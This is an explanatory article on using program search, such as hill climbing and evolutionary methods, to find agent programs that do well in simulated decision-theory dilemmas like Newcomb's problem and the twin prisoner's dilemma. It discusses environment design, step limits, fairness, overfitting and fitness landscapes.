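# Searching for agent programs in simulated dilemmas: speed, discovery and overfitting

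## What it means to search for an agent program

Searching for agent programs is a way of studying how an agent should make decisions. A researcher writes a decision problem as a small computer program, runs candidate agents in it, and measures how well each one does. The agents are also programs, and an automatic search keeps and modifies the best ones. The idea comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they should reason. The methods come mostly from game theory and evolutionary computation, which borrows variation and selection from biology.

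A dilemma here is a decision problem in which plausible rules of choice disagree, usually because someone else copies, predicts or responds to the agent. Philosophers have argued over some dilemmas for more than fifty years. Program search is an attempt to find a decision procedure, a rule that gives the right action across many dilemmas, by simulating the dilemmas and seeing which programs earn the most.

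### A vacuum cleaner as an agent program

An agent program receives observations and returns an action. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence uses the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. In *Intelligent agents*, Roli's revision of the book's slides, the cleaner observes which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. A sensible program has four lines: on a dirty A, suck; on a clean A, move right; on a dirty B, suck; on a clean B, move left.

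An environment program takes an agent program as input, runs it one or more times and returns the agent's payoff. A search can use this payoff as the fitness, the score by which it ranks agent programs. In the cleaner example, the environment program might run the agent for ten steps and award a point for each clean square at the end of every step. Suppose both squares start dirty and the cleaner starts on A. The four-line program cleans A, moves to B, cleans B on the third step and earns 18 points. If the line for a clean A is "do nothing" instead, the cleaner stays on A for the rest of the run and earns 10.

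Hill climbing changes one program slightly and keeps the change if fitness rises. Starting from the 10-point program, it would try small edits until one restored "move right" and raised the score to 18. Evolutionary search varies a population of programs and selects among them by fitness.

Training environments are the ones whose scores guide the search. If the cleaner starts on A in all of them, a program that does nothing on a clean B also earns 18 points, because A is already clean by the time the cleaner reaches B. Fitness therefore does not favor the better program. Held-out environments are not used in the search, and the researcher uses them only to test the result. If the cleaner starts on B in a held-out environment, this program cleans B, stops, and earns 10 points, while the sensible program earns 18. Overfitting means scoring well in the training environments through features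 that do not carry over to others of the same kind.

### Four dilemmas

A dirty floor responds only to what the cleaner does. But an environment program has the whole agent program as its input, so it can do more than respond to the agent's actions. In a dilemma, it might run two copies of the agent, or run the agent early to see what it will do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Simulations commonly use payoffs of 3 each for two cooperators and 1 each for two defectors; if only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both get less if both defect than if both cooperate.

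In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the same agent program plays both sides. If the program is deterministic and both copies receive the same observation, they either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 each, so the cooperating program earns more. Randomness doesn't help, because a program that cooperates with probability p, with a separate coin toss for each copy, earns 1 + 3p − p² points on average, which rises to 3 at p = 1. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the dilemma with two people, psychological twins in separate rooms who know that they reason in the same way.

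Newcomb's problem has one player and a predictor, a part of the environment that forecasts the agent's action. According to *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), the physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, the predictor puts the million in box B if and only if it predicts one-boxing.

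The predictor in Yudkowsky and Soares's version has been right 99% of the time. If that accuracy holds for every kind of agent, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. One-boxers would still average more at any accuracy above 50.05%, which matters for simulation because a researcher may have only a crude predictor.

The last dilemma is the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. To program this dilemma, a researcher has to let the predictor run the agent on an observation that may never occur in the real run. For example, if the predictor is perfect, an agent program that would take both boxes on seeing them full always finds B empty, and earns at most $1,000.

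### Three theories of how to choose

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. An act cannot change the contents of a box that the predictor has already filled, or the choice of a twin in another room, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against the twin.

Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn of. One-boxing is good news about what is in the box, and cooperating is good news about what the twin does, so an evidential decision theorist one-boxes and cooperates.

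Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory, the view that an agent should choose the best output for its decision function, given that every copy or accurate model of that function gives the same output. A functional decision theorist also one-boxes and cooperates, because the predictor's model and the twin would make the same choice.

Evidential and functional decision theory, which agree so far, disagree on the transparent problem. Once an evidential decision theorist can see the million, taking one box gives her no further evidence that it is there, so she takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would. A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000. Many people find that absurd, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as another, in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert and gives him a lift only if she predicts that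 he will pay her $1,000 once he is safely in town. Most people think he should pay.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes an agent that follows functional decision theory and cooperates with its twin, but not with an opponent that doesn't share its decision function. The paper also considers a case where the two players' decisions match 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth 2.4 points (0.8 × 3) and defecting 1.8 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5), so the agent still cooperates. Cooperating is worth more as long as the decisions match more than five times in seven, or about 71% of the time. The best program therefore depends on which other agents are in the environment, so whoever chooses the training opponents partly determines which program the search finds.

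One-boxers earn more in Newcomb's problem, but causal decision theorists standardly reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They point out that anyone can invent a predictor that pays people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is wise. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the action it expects, whatever reasoning led there, and that any agent is free to be a predictable one-boxer. Program search can't settle this argument because it defines fitness as earnings, which assumes one side from the start. A causal decision theorist can accept every result of such a search and still hold that the winning program acted irrationally.

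A search selects a whole program before the environment runs, which amounts to what Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call ex ante policy optimisation, or picking the best policy in advance. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to one-box. They also study how a causal decision theorist might come to one-box. If she thinks she may be inside a simulation that the predictor is running to decide what to put in the box, then one-boxing could cause the predictor to fill it. This thought is plausible in a programmed Newcomb's problem where the predictor works by running the agent, since one of the runs really is the prediction.

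### The 2019 proposal

*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, posted to the AI Alignment Forum by a user called lemonhope in August 2019, describes a plan to search for agents in dilemmas like these. The post came out of a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory. Participants had all of 22 August to write up ideas they had been thinking about (Pace, 2019, *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*).

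lemonhope had been thinking about embedded agents, that is, agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is an informal survey of why good reasoning is hard to formalise for them. An embedded agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as one more physical system, made of parts that can change. lemonhope's thought was that building agents which live inside a small automaton (a simulated world that advances step by step under fixed rules) and do well in dilemmas there would turn this into a concrete task, with progress that anyone could gauge.

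In the proposed world, a strip of memory much like that of the programming game Core War, agents collect dollars. A user gives the software an environment file and one or more agent files and gets back the number of dollars each agent collected. The user can run two agents separately in the transparent Newcomb problem and compare their totals. lemonhope also wants the automaton to "run fast, so hill climbing over agent programs is feasible", and suggests a contest with public and private environments. Competitors would design agents that score well in the public environments, then submit them for scoring in the private ones, as in Kaggle's data-science contests. The post presents this as a way to reduce overfitting, but private environments reveal overfitting and reduce it only to the extent that designers expect the test and build more general agents in response.

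lemonhope wants many dilemmas in the collection because, as the post puts it, "it's trivial to make an agent which passes one dilemma". A program that ignores its input and always returns "take box B" passes Newcomb's problem and contains no reasoning whatever. Even several dilemmas may not be enough. Suppose the environments label actions with numbers, and 1 happens to mean "one-box" in both of Newcomb's problems and "cooperate" in the twin dilemma. A program that always returns 1 then gets the most it can in all three. To catch it, a researcher would have to shuffle the labels or add environments where a fixed answer loses, such as an ordinary prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always defects. lemonhope particularly wants to include the "5 and 10" problem, in which the agent simply chooses between $5 and $10, and insists that the agent must discover the available actions and their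 values for itself. The designer can't write them into the agent, because the same code has to work everywhere.

In the post, lemonhope anticipates the objection that a human or an evolutionary algorithm designs the agents from outside the world, which seems to dodge the problem of being embedded. lemonhope replies that the designer cannot interfere once the simulation starts, so whatever the designer knows must be in the program if it is to succeed in a variety of environments. A commenter objected that counting an agent's dollars requires a fixed boundary around the agent, which embedded agents aren't supposed to have. lemonhope agreed that this "feels fishy". The post is a plan and reports no results. lemonhope writes that perhaps the most likely failure is that the search would find successful agents nobody could understand.

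### Why search, and what stands in the way

Search is attractive because nobody has to program a decision theory first. This is especially helpful for functional decision theory, which is hard to program. To weigh an option, a functional decision theorist must imagine her decision function returning an output that it logically does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly concludes that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how functional decision theorists could find out what they need to know.

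Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a way around the problem, in which the agent goes through a list of other decision functions, asks how much she would earn with each, and imitates the best. They argue that this fails because the predictor is still predicting the function she actually has. She would have to imagine the predictor responding to a function she doesn't have, which brings back the original problem. A search that runs outside the environment avoids this because it swaps in a new agent program and runs the environment again, so every twin and predictor inside works with the new program.

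*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) goes further and defines functional decision theory in these terms, as a search through all possible policy programs for the one that finishes with the most utility, given a computable representation of the environment. This is much easier to understand than the original definition, but it assumes that the searcher has the environment's code. The resulting agent program usually won't have that code and must rely on its observations.

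It is also impossible to search all possible programs, so speed is the first practical question. The vacuum cleaner has four possible observations and four actions, so there are only 256 programs that respond to the latest observation alone. If programs can respond to the last two observations, there are about 1.1 trillion, and trying them all in a single environment would take nearly 13 days at a million runs a second. With three observations there are more than 10^50 programs, too many for any computer to try. A search therefore has to sample programs, and faster runs let it sample more. Dilemmas make the runs slower, since a predictor that works by simulation runs the agent at least once more.

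Speed is of little use if small changes to a program don't improve its score, so the next question is discovery, or whether a series of small improvements ever leads to the interesting programs. lemonhope's sketch of an agent for the transparent Newcomb problem suggests why it might not. The agent searches its surroundings for other programs, works out that one of them copies and runs agents, infers that this program controls the walls around the money, infers that one-boxing brings the larger reward, and only then one-boxes. The first four steps earn nothing by themselves. A program that one-boxes without any of them gets the same million, and hill climbing will find it far sooner.

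That blind one-boxer also shows how overfitting can happen. If the training environments happen to reward it, it is as fit as a program that has inferred what the predictor is doing. Their fitness differs only in an environment where one-boxing is a mistake.

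## Writing the dilemmas as programs

To turn a dilemma into an environment program, a researcher has the environment call the agent at every point where the outcome depends on what the agent would do. Newcomb's problem has two such points, the prediction and the choice. In Python, the whole problem fits in a function of five lines:

```python
def newcomb(agent):
    forecast = agent()
    box_b = 1_000_000 if forecast == "one-box" else 0
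    choice = agent()
    return box_b if choice == "one-box" else box_b + 1_000
```

If the agent program always returns "one-box", the forecast is "one-box" and box B contains the million. The second call also returns "one-box", so the agent leaves the $1,000 and the function returns 1,000,000. If the program always returns "two-box", the function returns 1,000. The researcher doesn't have to specify how the forecast relates to the choice, because both come from the same program.

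Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote Newcomb's problem in much the same way, but he wanted an agent that could work out the right choice from inside the function. His agent has the source code of the world and of itself. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if the agent one-boxes, the world returns 1,000,000" and takes the action with the largest proven payoff. A reader pointed out that for worlds like this one, someone outside could replace every call to the agent with a constant, run the function, and keep the constant that returns the most. Slepnev admitted that his algorithm didn't add much to that. Program search also works from outside the function, but it tries whole programs instead of constants.

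Slepnev's agent does have one advantage when the predictor is a separate program that always gives the same answer as the agent. The agent may be able to prove this and take it into account. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) explains the sense in which an agent can control a world whose code doesn't explicitly depend on it. A search can't use such a world, because when it swaps in a new candidate, a separately written predictor goes on forecasting the old one. The environment therefore has to call whichever program the search is testing.

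### Choosing a policy or choosing an act

Beren Millidge's *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search*, from June 2026, writes program search as a formula. Policy is the agent program, Env is the environment program, and Policy* is the policy for which Env returns the most utility:

Policy* = argmax over Policy of Env(Policy)

Millidge's twin dilemma calls the policy twice, once for each player. It returns 10 if both calls cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 20 and the cooperator gets −20. He allows two policies, "always cooperate" and "always defect", which score 10 and −5, so the formula selects cooperation.

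A deterministic policy can never reach the lines that return 20 and −20, because the two calls always return the same action. Yet a causal decision theorist relies on those lines when she argues that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the twin does.

Millidge thinks the causal decision theorist has a different environment in mind. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by imagining an intervention, which in Judea Pearl's theory of causation means setting a variable from outside and cutting it off from its usual causes. Millidge represents this with a second version of Newcomb's problem, in which an extra line overwrites the agent's decision after the policy has returned it. If the policy one-boxes and the override changes the decision to two-boxing, the agent collects $1,001,000. He compares the override to a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the agent's hardware at the moment of choice,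 which the predictor could not have foreseen. On his account, causal decision theory gives the right answer wherever such overrides are possible, and the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about what the environment permits. *Decisions are not about changing the world* makes the similar point that with a perfect predictor, there is no possible world in which a two-boxer wins.

A causal decision theorist can reject this diagnosis. She uses the intervention to work out what each act would bring about, and she doesn't have to believe that anything will override her. The five-line function above contains no override. If we pause it once the contents of box B are set, the remaining lines return $1,000 more for "two-box" than for "one-box", whatever amount the box holds. Her argument depends only on this difference, which holds in both of Millidge's versions.

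They disagree because Millidge compares whole programs before the function starts, while she compares acts at the moment of choice, with the boxes as they are. A formula that maximises over policies already uses his comparison, so the way he wrote the code may by itself settle the dispute. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls that theory's advice in the twin dilemma and the transparent Newcomb problem "insane".

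### When the predictor runs the agent

The easiest way to make a predictor accurate is to have it call the agent. If the researcher wants it to be right 99% of the time, she can reverse the answer in one run out of a hundred. But the agent's faults can then affect the environment too. If the agent program loops forever, the predictor never finishes, and the search hangs. The researcher can't screen out all such programs beforehand, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt.

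Agents that simulate the predictor cause a related problem. If the agent runs the predictor to find out whether box B is full, and the predictor runs the agent to decide whether to fill it, each call starts another and none returns. The researcher can cap the depth of the nesting, but the amount of computation still grows quickly. If the agent simulates the predictor once for each of its two options, and each simulated predictor runs the agent again, the number of runs doubles at every level, so ten levels of nesting take 2,047 runs of the agent.

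*The Darwin Game*, an account by an entrant in a tournament of submitted programs, describes these difficulties from the player's side. An opponent might choose at random, which makes simulating it useless. It might be so slow that running dozens of simulations per turn would take too long, or its code might contain a trap that disqualifies anyone who runs it. The entrant therefore simulated only opponents with at most two opening brackets in their code. Any working program needed two, so none were left for a dangerous call.

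The usual remedy is a step limit, often called fuel. The environment gives each run a fixed number of steps, and when one program runs another, the steps the second program uses count against the first program's limit. If the outermost program starts with 10,000 steps, it and all the simulations nested inside it can use at most 10,000 in total, however deep the nesting goes. If each program passes half its fuel to the program it simulates, the fuel falls below two steps after thirteen levels.

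The researcher must then decide what happens when a program runs out of fuel, and a careless decision can change which program wins. Suppose the predictor allows the agent 4,000 steps, the real choice allows 10,000, and the environment treats an unfinished prediction as one-boxing. A program that counts to 5,000 and then takes both boxes will collect $1,001,000, so a search that ranks programs by earnings will rank it above every program that actually one-boxes. The simplest fix is to use the same limit for both calls and pay nothing to a program that exceeds it.

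The default action can also determine whether two players cooperate. Suppose two programs each simulate the other and copy its move, but cooperate if the simulation runs out of fuel. The innermost simulated program cooperates by default, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on up to the real players. If the default is to defect, both players defect.

Millidge mentions randomness as another way to end the regress. For example, if each program has a one-in-ten chance of answering without simulating anything, a chain of simulations lasts ten runs on average. Endless chains become vanishingly unlikely, but an agent can still loop by itself, so the researcher still needs a step limit.

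An agent program can also exploit memory that survives from one call to the next. In the five-line function the prediction always comes first, so a program that keeps a counter can one-box on its first call and two-box on its second, and it too makes $1,001,000. To prevent this, the environment has to start a fresh copy of the agent for every call, with the same observation and no access to a clock. A deterministic program then cannot give the predictor one answer and act on another.

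### Function calls, memory strips and robots

So far the agent has stood outside the world it acts on and has affected it only through its answers. *Embedded Agency* calls such an agent "dualistic." With this setup, the agent can't damage the predictor or steal the money, and a run takes little more computation than running the agent alone. But the researcher can't write dilemmas in which the agent's own memory or machinery is part of the problem.

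lemonhope's plan, in *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, was to put the agent inside. The world is a circular strip of memory slots. Each slot holds a number and two marks, one for money and one for an instruction pointer, which shows the instruction an agent is about to carry out. An instruction takes up three slots, an operation and two arguments. All distances are relative, so an agent can't tell where on the strip it is. At each time step every agent carries out one instruction, and unless that was a jump, its pointer moves on by three slots. The only way to use information is through conditional instructions. One operation jumps if a given slot holds money, for instance, and another jumps if it holds somebody's pointer.

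Here the predictor is another program on the strip. In lemonhope's sketch for the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor searches the memory for the agent, copies it, surrounds the copy with walls, adds code that returns control at the end, and runs the copy. If the copy one-boxes, the predictor removes the walls around the money. lemonhope had no solution for copies that loop forever, escape, or move the money ("I have no idea about this part"), and suggested that perhaps the predictor should sit outside the universe, which would turn the prediction back into a function call. The automaton is also awkward for hill climbing, because a random edit can easily produce an invalid operation, and any invalid operation kills the agent.

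lemonhope thought of Botworld as useful but "pretty complex". Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote it at MIRI in 2014. It is a grid of squares in which robots move about and carry items, and MIRI presented it as a toy world for studying agents whose internal computations are part of their environment. Soares (2014), in *Illiterate Botworld*, gives the complete code. A robot's memory consists of registers, one of which holds its program, another its latest input and another the command it wants to carry out. It can move, lift or drop an item, inspect or destroy another robot, build a new one, or pass. A robot that inspects another receives a copy of the other's entire memory, unless the target has enough shields or leaves the square. Each player scores the value of whatever the robots in her home square are carrying at the end.

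Botworld's prisoner's dilemma lasts one turn. Each robot holds an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other player, and either stays in its home square or walks into the other's. If both walk, each player gets $2, and if both stay, each gets $1. If only one walks, its player gets nothing and the other player gets $3. Walking is therefore cooperating, although the robots have no "cooperate" instruction.

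Botworld's physics limits each robot's processor to a fixed number of instructions per turn. Memory carries over, so a long computation continues on the next turn. A robot in an endless loop never writes a command and stands still. This solves the halting problem that defeated lemonhope, but a Botworld predictor has to run its simulation within its own instruction limit. It will normally need several instructions to imitate each of the other robot's, so it can keep up only if its processor is much faster. Random edits are as dangerous as in lemonhope's automaton, since a single illegal instruction clears all of a robot's registers.

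In return, Botworld offers dilemmas that a function call can't express. In its Precommitment game, a robot called Omega will trade cargo worth $100 for cargo worth $1, but it is too slow to simulate its partner. So it reads the partner's first eight registers and trades only if they contain a particular short program that is certain to hand over the $1 cargo. The partner has to rewrite its own memory to win. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, can't do this even with unlimited computing power, because it controls only what goes into its output register. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) has since given a rigorous treatment of the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as an embedded agent.

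The function call seems clearly better for a first search. All four dilemmas of the previous section fit it, and it avoids a search in which most programs crash. A researcher interested in self-modification would need one of the other designs, despite their drawbacks.

### Fair and unfair environments

In the Precommitment game, two robots that would both hand over the cargo can get different payoffs because their registers look different. This can't happen if the environment calls the agent program as a function and uses only the answers it returns. An environment is fair if any two programs that return the same actions on the same observations earn the same payoff. The five-line Newcomb function is fair. A researcher can test an environment for fairness by rewriting an agent program without changing its behaviour and checking whether its payoff changes. Step limits introduce a little unfairness,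 since a slow program can run out of steps where a faster one with the same answers finishes.

Without some such restriction, asking for the best agent makes no sense. For any agent program, a researcher can write an environment that compares the submitted code with that program and gives a reward of 0 if they match and 1 otherwise. Every program therefore comes last in at least one environment, so none can do well in all of them.

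Even when every environment is fair, one program may not be able to do well in all of them. Suppose one environment gives a payoff of 1 for cooperating, another gives a payoff of 1 for defecting, and both give the agent the same observation. Both are fair, but a program that gets 1 in one of them gets nothing in the other. A decision procedure can do well in both only if its observations differ between them, so the researcher has to choose the agent's observations as carefully as the payoffs.

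Some unfair environments are realistic. Soares describes a game in which a robot called Rob could exploit Omega, but only after an intensive computation to find out how. The computation gives off heat, and Omega defects if it detects any. Rob gets 2 if he cooperates without doing the computation and only 1 if he does it, even if he cooperates in the end. The game is unfair by the definition above, since the payoff depends on how Rob reaches his decision. But real computers do give off heat, and other agents can measure it. Studying only fair environments leaves such cases out. This is reasonable when the aim is to study choices, as long as the researcher limits her claims about the winning program to fair environments.

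### A suite of four environments

After Soares released Botworld, a reader asked whether it could test decision theories experimentally, by pitting programs that follow different theories against each other in many scenarios and comparing their scores. Another reader doubted that anyone would learn much, because nobody knows how to program these theories in general, and a case simple enough to program what each theory would do is probably simple enough to work out by hand.

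This is a good objection to coding up a theory's known choice and then watching the program make it. It has less force against program search, where the researcher writes only the environments and the search supplies the agents. Short programs can also be hard to analyse once they read each other's code. Critch (2022) argues that even the outcomes of single games between such programs remain counterintuitive and poorly understood. A case that someone can solve by hand is also useful, because the researcher can check whether the search finds the right answer.

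In one such suite, the agent program sees two bits. The run bit is true if the other party runs the agent's program, and the box bit is true if the problem involves boxes rather than prisoners. The agent has only two actions, and one-boxing counts as cooperating. Payoffs for the boxes are in thousands of dollars.

```python
PAYOFF = {("C", "C"): 3, ("C", "D"): 0,
          ("D", "C"): 5, ("D", "D"): 1}

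def twin(agent):
    return PAYOFF[agent(True, False), agent(True, False)]

def fixed_defector(agent):
    return PAYOFF[agent(False, False), "D"]

def predictor(agent):
    box_b = 1000 if agent(True, True) == "C" else 0
    return box_b if agent(True, True) == "C" else box_b + 1

def coin_flip(agent):
    box_b = random.choice([0, 1000])
    return box_b if agent(False, True) == "C" else box_b + 1
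```

The fixed defector and the coin flip are included to catch programs that always cooperate. In the coin-flip environment, nobody predicts the agent's choice, so an agent that leaves the smaller box behind gives up its contents and gains nothing.

| Environment | Run bit | Box bit | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin dilemma | true | false | 3 | 1 |
| Fixed defector | false | false | 0 | 1 |
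| Simulating predictor | true | true | 1,000 | 1 |
| Coin-flip box | false | true | 500 on average | 501 on average |

Adding up the raw payoffs would make a poor fitness score because the predictor's million outweighs everything else. A program that makes the better choice everywhere gets 1,505, while one that always cooperates gets 1,503. So the researcher rescales the payoffs in each environment, subtracting the lower of the two figures in the table and dividing by the difference between them. The better action then scores 1 and the worse one 0, and a perfect program scores 4 in total. In the coin-flip environment, the actions get these scores only on average, because the coin changes the payoff by 1,000 and the choice changes it by 1.

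Two bits give four possible observations, and a deterministic program is a list of four answers, so there are 16 programs. The best one cooperates exactly when the run bit is true, and it scores 4. Always cooperating, always defecting, and both programs that depend only on the box bit score 2. Each wrong answer lowers the score by one point, so hill climbing can correct them one at a time.

Causal decision theory recommends defecting in all four environments and scores 2. Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend the best rule, so the suite can't distinguish them. To distinguish them, the researcher would need something like the transparent Newcomb problem, with an extra bit that shows whether box B is full.

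It must be said that the run bit gives away most of the answer. Recognising that someone else is running your program is the difficult part of these dilemmas, and here the environment simply announces it. Without the run bit, the twin would look the same as the fixed defector and the predictor the same as the coin flip, and every deterministic program would score 2. (A program that cooperates half the time with the prisoners would do slightly better, at 2.125, because mismatched twins average 2.5 points each, which is nearly as good as cooperating.)

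The bit is also an unreliable guide outside the suite. Suppose the researcher adds a contrary predictor, which also runs the agent's program but fills box B only if it predicts two-boxing. The agent sees the same two bits as with the ordinary predictor, but now two-boxing earns 1,001 and one-boxing earns nothing. The best rule from the original suite scores zero here because it takes into account that somebody is running the program but not what they do with the result.

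A harder suite would replace the run bit with the text of the other party's program. An agent would then have to find the call to itself in that text and work out how the payoff depends on the answer. This would distinguish the contrary predictor from the ordinary one and restore the inference steps in lemonhope's sketch.

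## Choosing a form for the agents and a search method

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* takes the best policy from a list of all possible policies, and Millidge leaves aside how to do this when the list is infinite. To build a working search, a researcher has to decide what form an agent program may take and how the search moves from one program to another. The form determines which programs the search can find. The two decisions depend on each other, because a change that does little harm to an agent written as a table can stop one written in Python from running.

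### Five forms for an agent program

| Form | What it can express | How often a random change breaks it | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A fixed response to each observation | Never | Easy while the table is small |
| Finite state machine | Responses that depend on a limited memory | Never | Hard beyond a few states |
| Expression tree | Any formula built from the chosen functions | Never, if every function accepts every input | Good for small trees |
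| Assembly code | Any computation, including self-modification | Often | Poor |
| Ordinary source code | Any computation | Nearly always, if the change ignores grammar | Good for short programs |

The two-bit agents in the four-environment suite are lookup tables with four entries, but such tables grow quickly as the input gets longer. An agent that responds to its last five pairs of bits needs 1,024 entries. If the observation is the text of another program, as in the harder version of the suite, the table needs an entry for every possible text.

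A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. Each combination of state and observation determines an action and a next state. Two states are enough for a player that cooperates until its opponent first defects, and defects in every round after that. A table based only on the opponent's last five moves can't do this, because once the opponent has cooperated five times in a row, the earlier defection is no longer among those moves.

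In *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents*, Koza describes a state machine that Jefferson, Collins and colleagues evolved for an "artificial ant". The ant follows a winding trail of 89 stones, with gaps, on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, and it sees only the square in front of it. The machine has up to 32 states, so there are 64 combinations of state and observation. Each combination takes seven bits, two for the action and five for the next state, and another five bits give the starting state, so an ant is a string of 453 bits. A search can flip any bit and the machine will still run, but nobody can tell from the bits what a particular state is for.

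An expression tree is a formula in which functions take other parts of the formula as their inputs. The best rule in the suite is a very small tree, IF(run bit, cooperate, defect). Koza requires every function to accept whatever any other function returns, so the search can replace any part of a tree with any other part. His ant is a tree built from the three movements, a test for a stone ahead, and a function that performs actions in sequence. One of his searches found a perfect ant whose whole program is to advance if there is a stone ahead, and otherwise to look right, look left and step forward. Koza gave his ants 400 time steps and Jefferson's team allowed 200, so the two results don't show which form is better. A tree without loops always finishes, which removes the halting problem, but it can't simulate another program unless the researcher supplies a function that does so.

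Assembly code is a list of simple machine instructions, such as "copy this number" or "jump back three places". lemonhope's memory strip uses it, and so does Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved Core War programs in *Digital Red Queen* and report that small changes in the code can drastically change which program wins. They argue that a search needs some prior knowledge of what good code looks like when most mutations produce programs that don't work.

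Ordinary source code is even more fragile if the search edits it blindly. In Python, the best rule in the suite is `return "C" if run else "D"`, which has 26 characters. There are about 2,400 ways to replace one of them with another printable character. Changing the C to a D gives a program that always defects, and changing the D to a C gives one that always cooperates. Nearly all the other changes cause an error or leave the behaviour unchanged.

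### Hill climbing on two problems

Hill climbing with restarts works as follows:

1. Generate a random agent program, run it in the training environments and record its fitness.
2. Change one randomly chosen part of the program.
3. Run the changed program. Keep it if its fitness is higher, and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until many changes in a row have failed.
5. Save the result and start again from a new random program. When time runs out, return the best program saved.

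In the four-environment suite, the table that always defects scores 2. Two of its four entries are wrong, since it should cooperate with its twin and one-box for the simulating predictor. Suppose each proposal flips one entry at random. The first correction takes two proposals on average, because half the entries are wrong. The second takes four more, because only one entry in four is still wrong. The search therefore needs about six proposals in all, and it can make the corrections in either order.

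This calculation assumes that the search uses the true average payoff of each table. In the coin-flip environment, the coin affects the payoff far more than the choice does, so a researcher who ran two tables independently would need about two million runs of each before the difference of 1 reached two standard errors. A simple fix is to give both tables the same coin flips. Defecting then earns exactly 1 more in every run, so one run of each table is enough to show the difference.

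In many games the players' luck can't be matched so neatly. Cauwet and Teytaud (2018), in *Surprising strategies obtained by stochastic optimization in partially observable games*, tuned the parameters of strategies for 12 games, including Battleship and several card games. They point out that if two players of almost equal strength play 101 games and the search keeps whichever wins at least 51, it can pick the weaker player almost half the time. Their search instead keeps playing until a statistical test finds a difference between the two players, or until it has estimated the winning rate to within 0.01. It also doubles the size of its changes after each success and multiplies it by 0.84 after each failure, so the size stays roughly constant when one proposal in five succeeds.

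For a larger problem, take a program with ten slots and 16 possible instructions for each slot, and suppose that only one combination of instructions is correct. At each step the search puts a random instruction in a random slot, so there are 160 possible proposals. If each correct instruction earns a point and all ten start out wrong, ten of the 160 proposals are improvements, and the first improvement takes 16 tries on average. When only one slot is still wrong, a single proposal helps, and finding it takes 160 tries. The whole search takes

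160 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 470 proposals.

Now suppose that only the complete program earns anything. A program with nine correct instructions scores the same as one with none, so fitness cannot guide the search. The search has to find one program among 16^10, or about 1.1 trillion, by chance. That is more than two billion times as many candidates as before, and a faster simulator is unlikely to compensate.

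Even one intermediate reward greatly shortens the search. If each correct half of the program earns a point, the search can redraw one randomly chosen half at a time. Each half has 16^5, or about a million, possible versions, and the whole search takes about three million proposals.

### Plateaus, local optima and partial credit

Researchers often picture a fitness landscape, in which each program is a place, its neighbours are the programs one change away, and its fitness is its height. When all the incomplete ten-instruction programs score zero, they form a plateau, a flat region where no single change affects the score. A local optimum is a program that scores higher than all its neighbours but lower than some program further away. A hill climber that reaches one stays there until it restarts.

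The harder version of the suite, in which the agent sees the other party's program instead of the run bit, can have both plateaus and local optima. Every deterministic program that ignores the text scores 2. To score 4, a program needs one part that searches the text for a call to the agent and another that chooses an action based on the result. Adding only the search doesn't change the agent's actions, so the score stays at 2 and the program is on a plateau. If the researcher also deducts 0.1 for each added part to keep programs short, a program that searches the text but ignores the result scores 1.9. Hill climbing then rejects that program and stays at "always cooperate", which is now a local optimum, although adding both parts would bring the score to 3.8.

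The obvious remedy is partial credit. If searching the text earns a bonus of 0.5, a program that only searches scores 2.4 and survives long enough to acquire the part that uses the result. But the researcher must be careful about what she rewards. If every search earns the bonus, a program that searches the text ten times and ignores the result each time scores 6, while one that searches once and then makes all the right choices scores 4.3. Adding another pointless search is also a much easier step for the hill climber than starting to make decisions.

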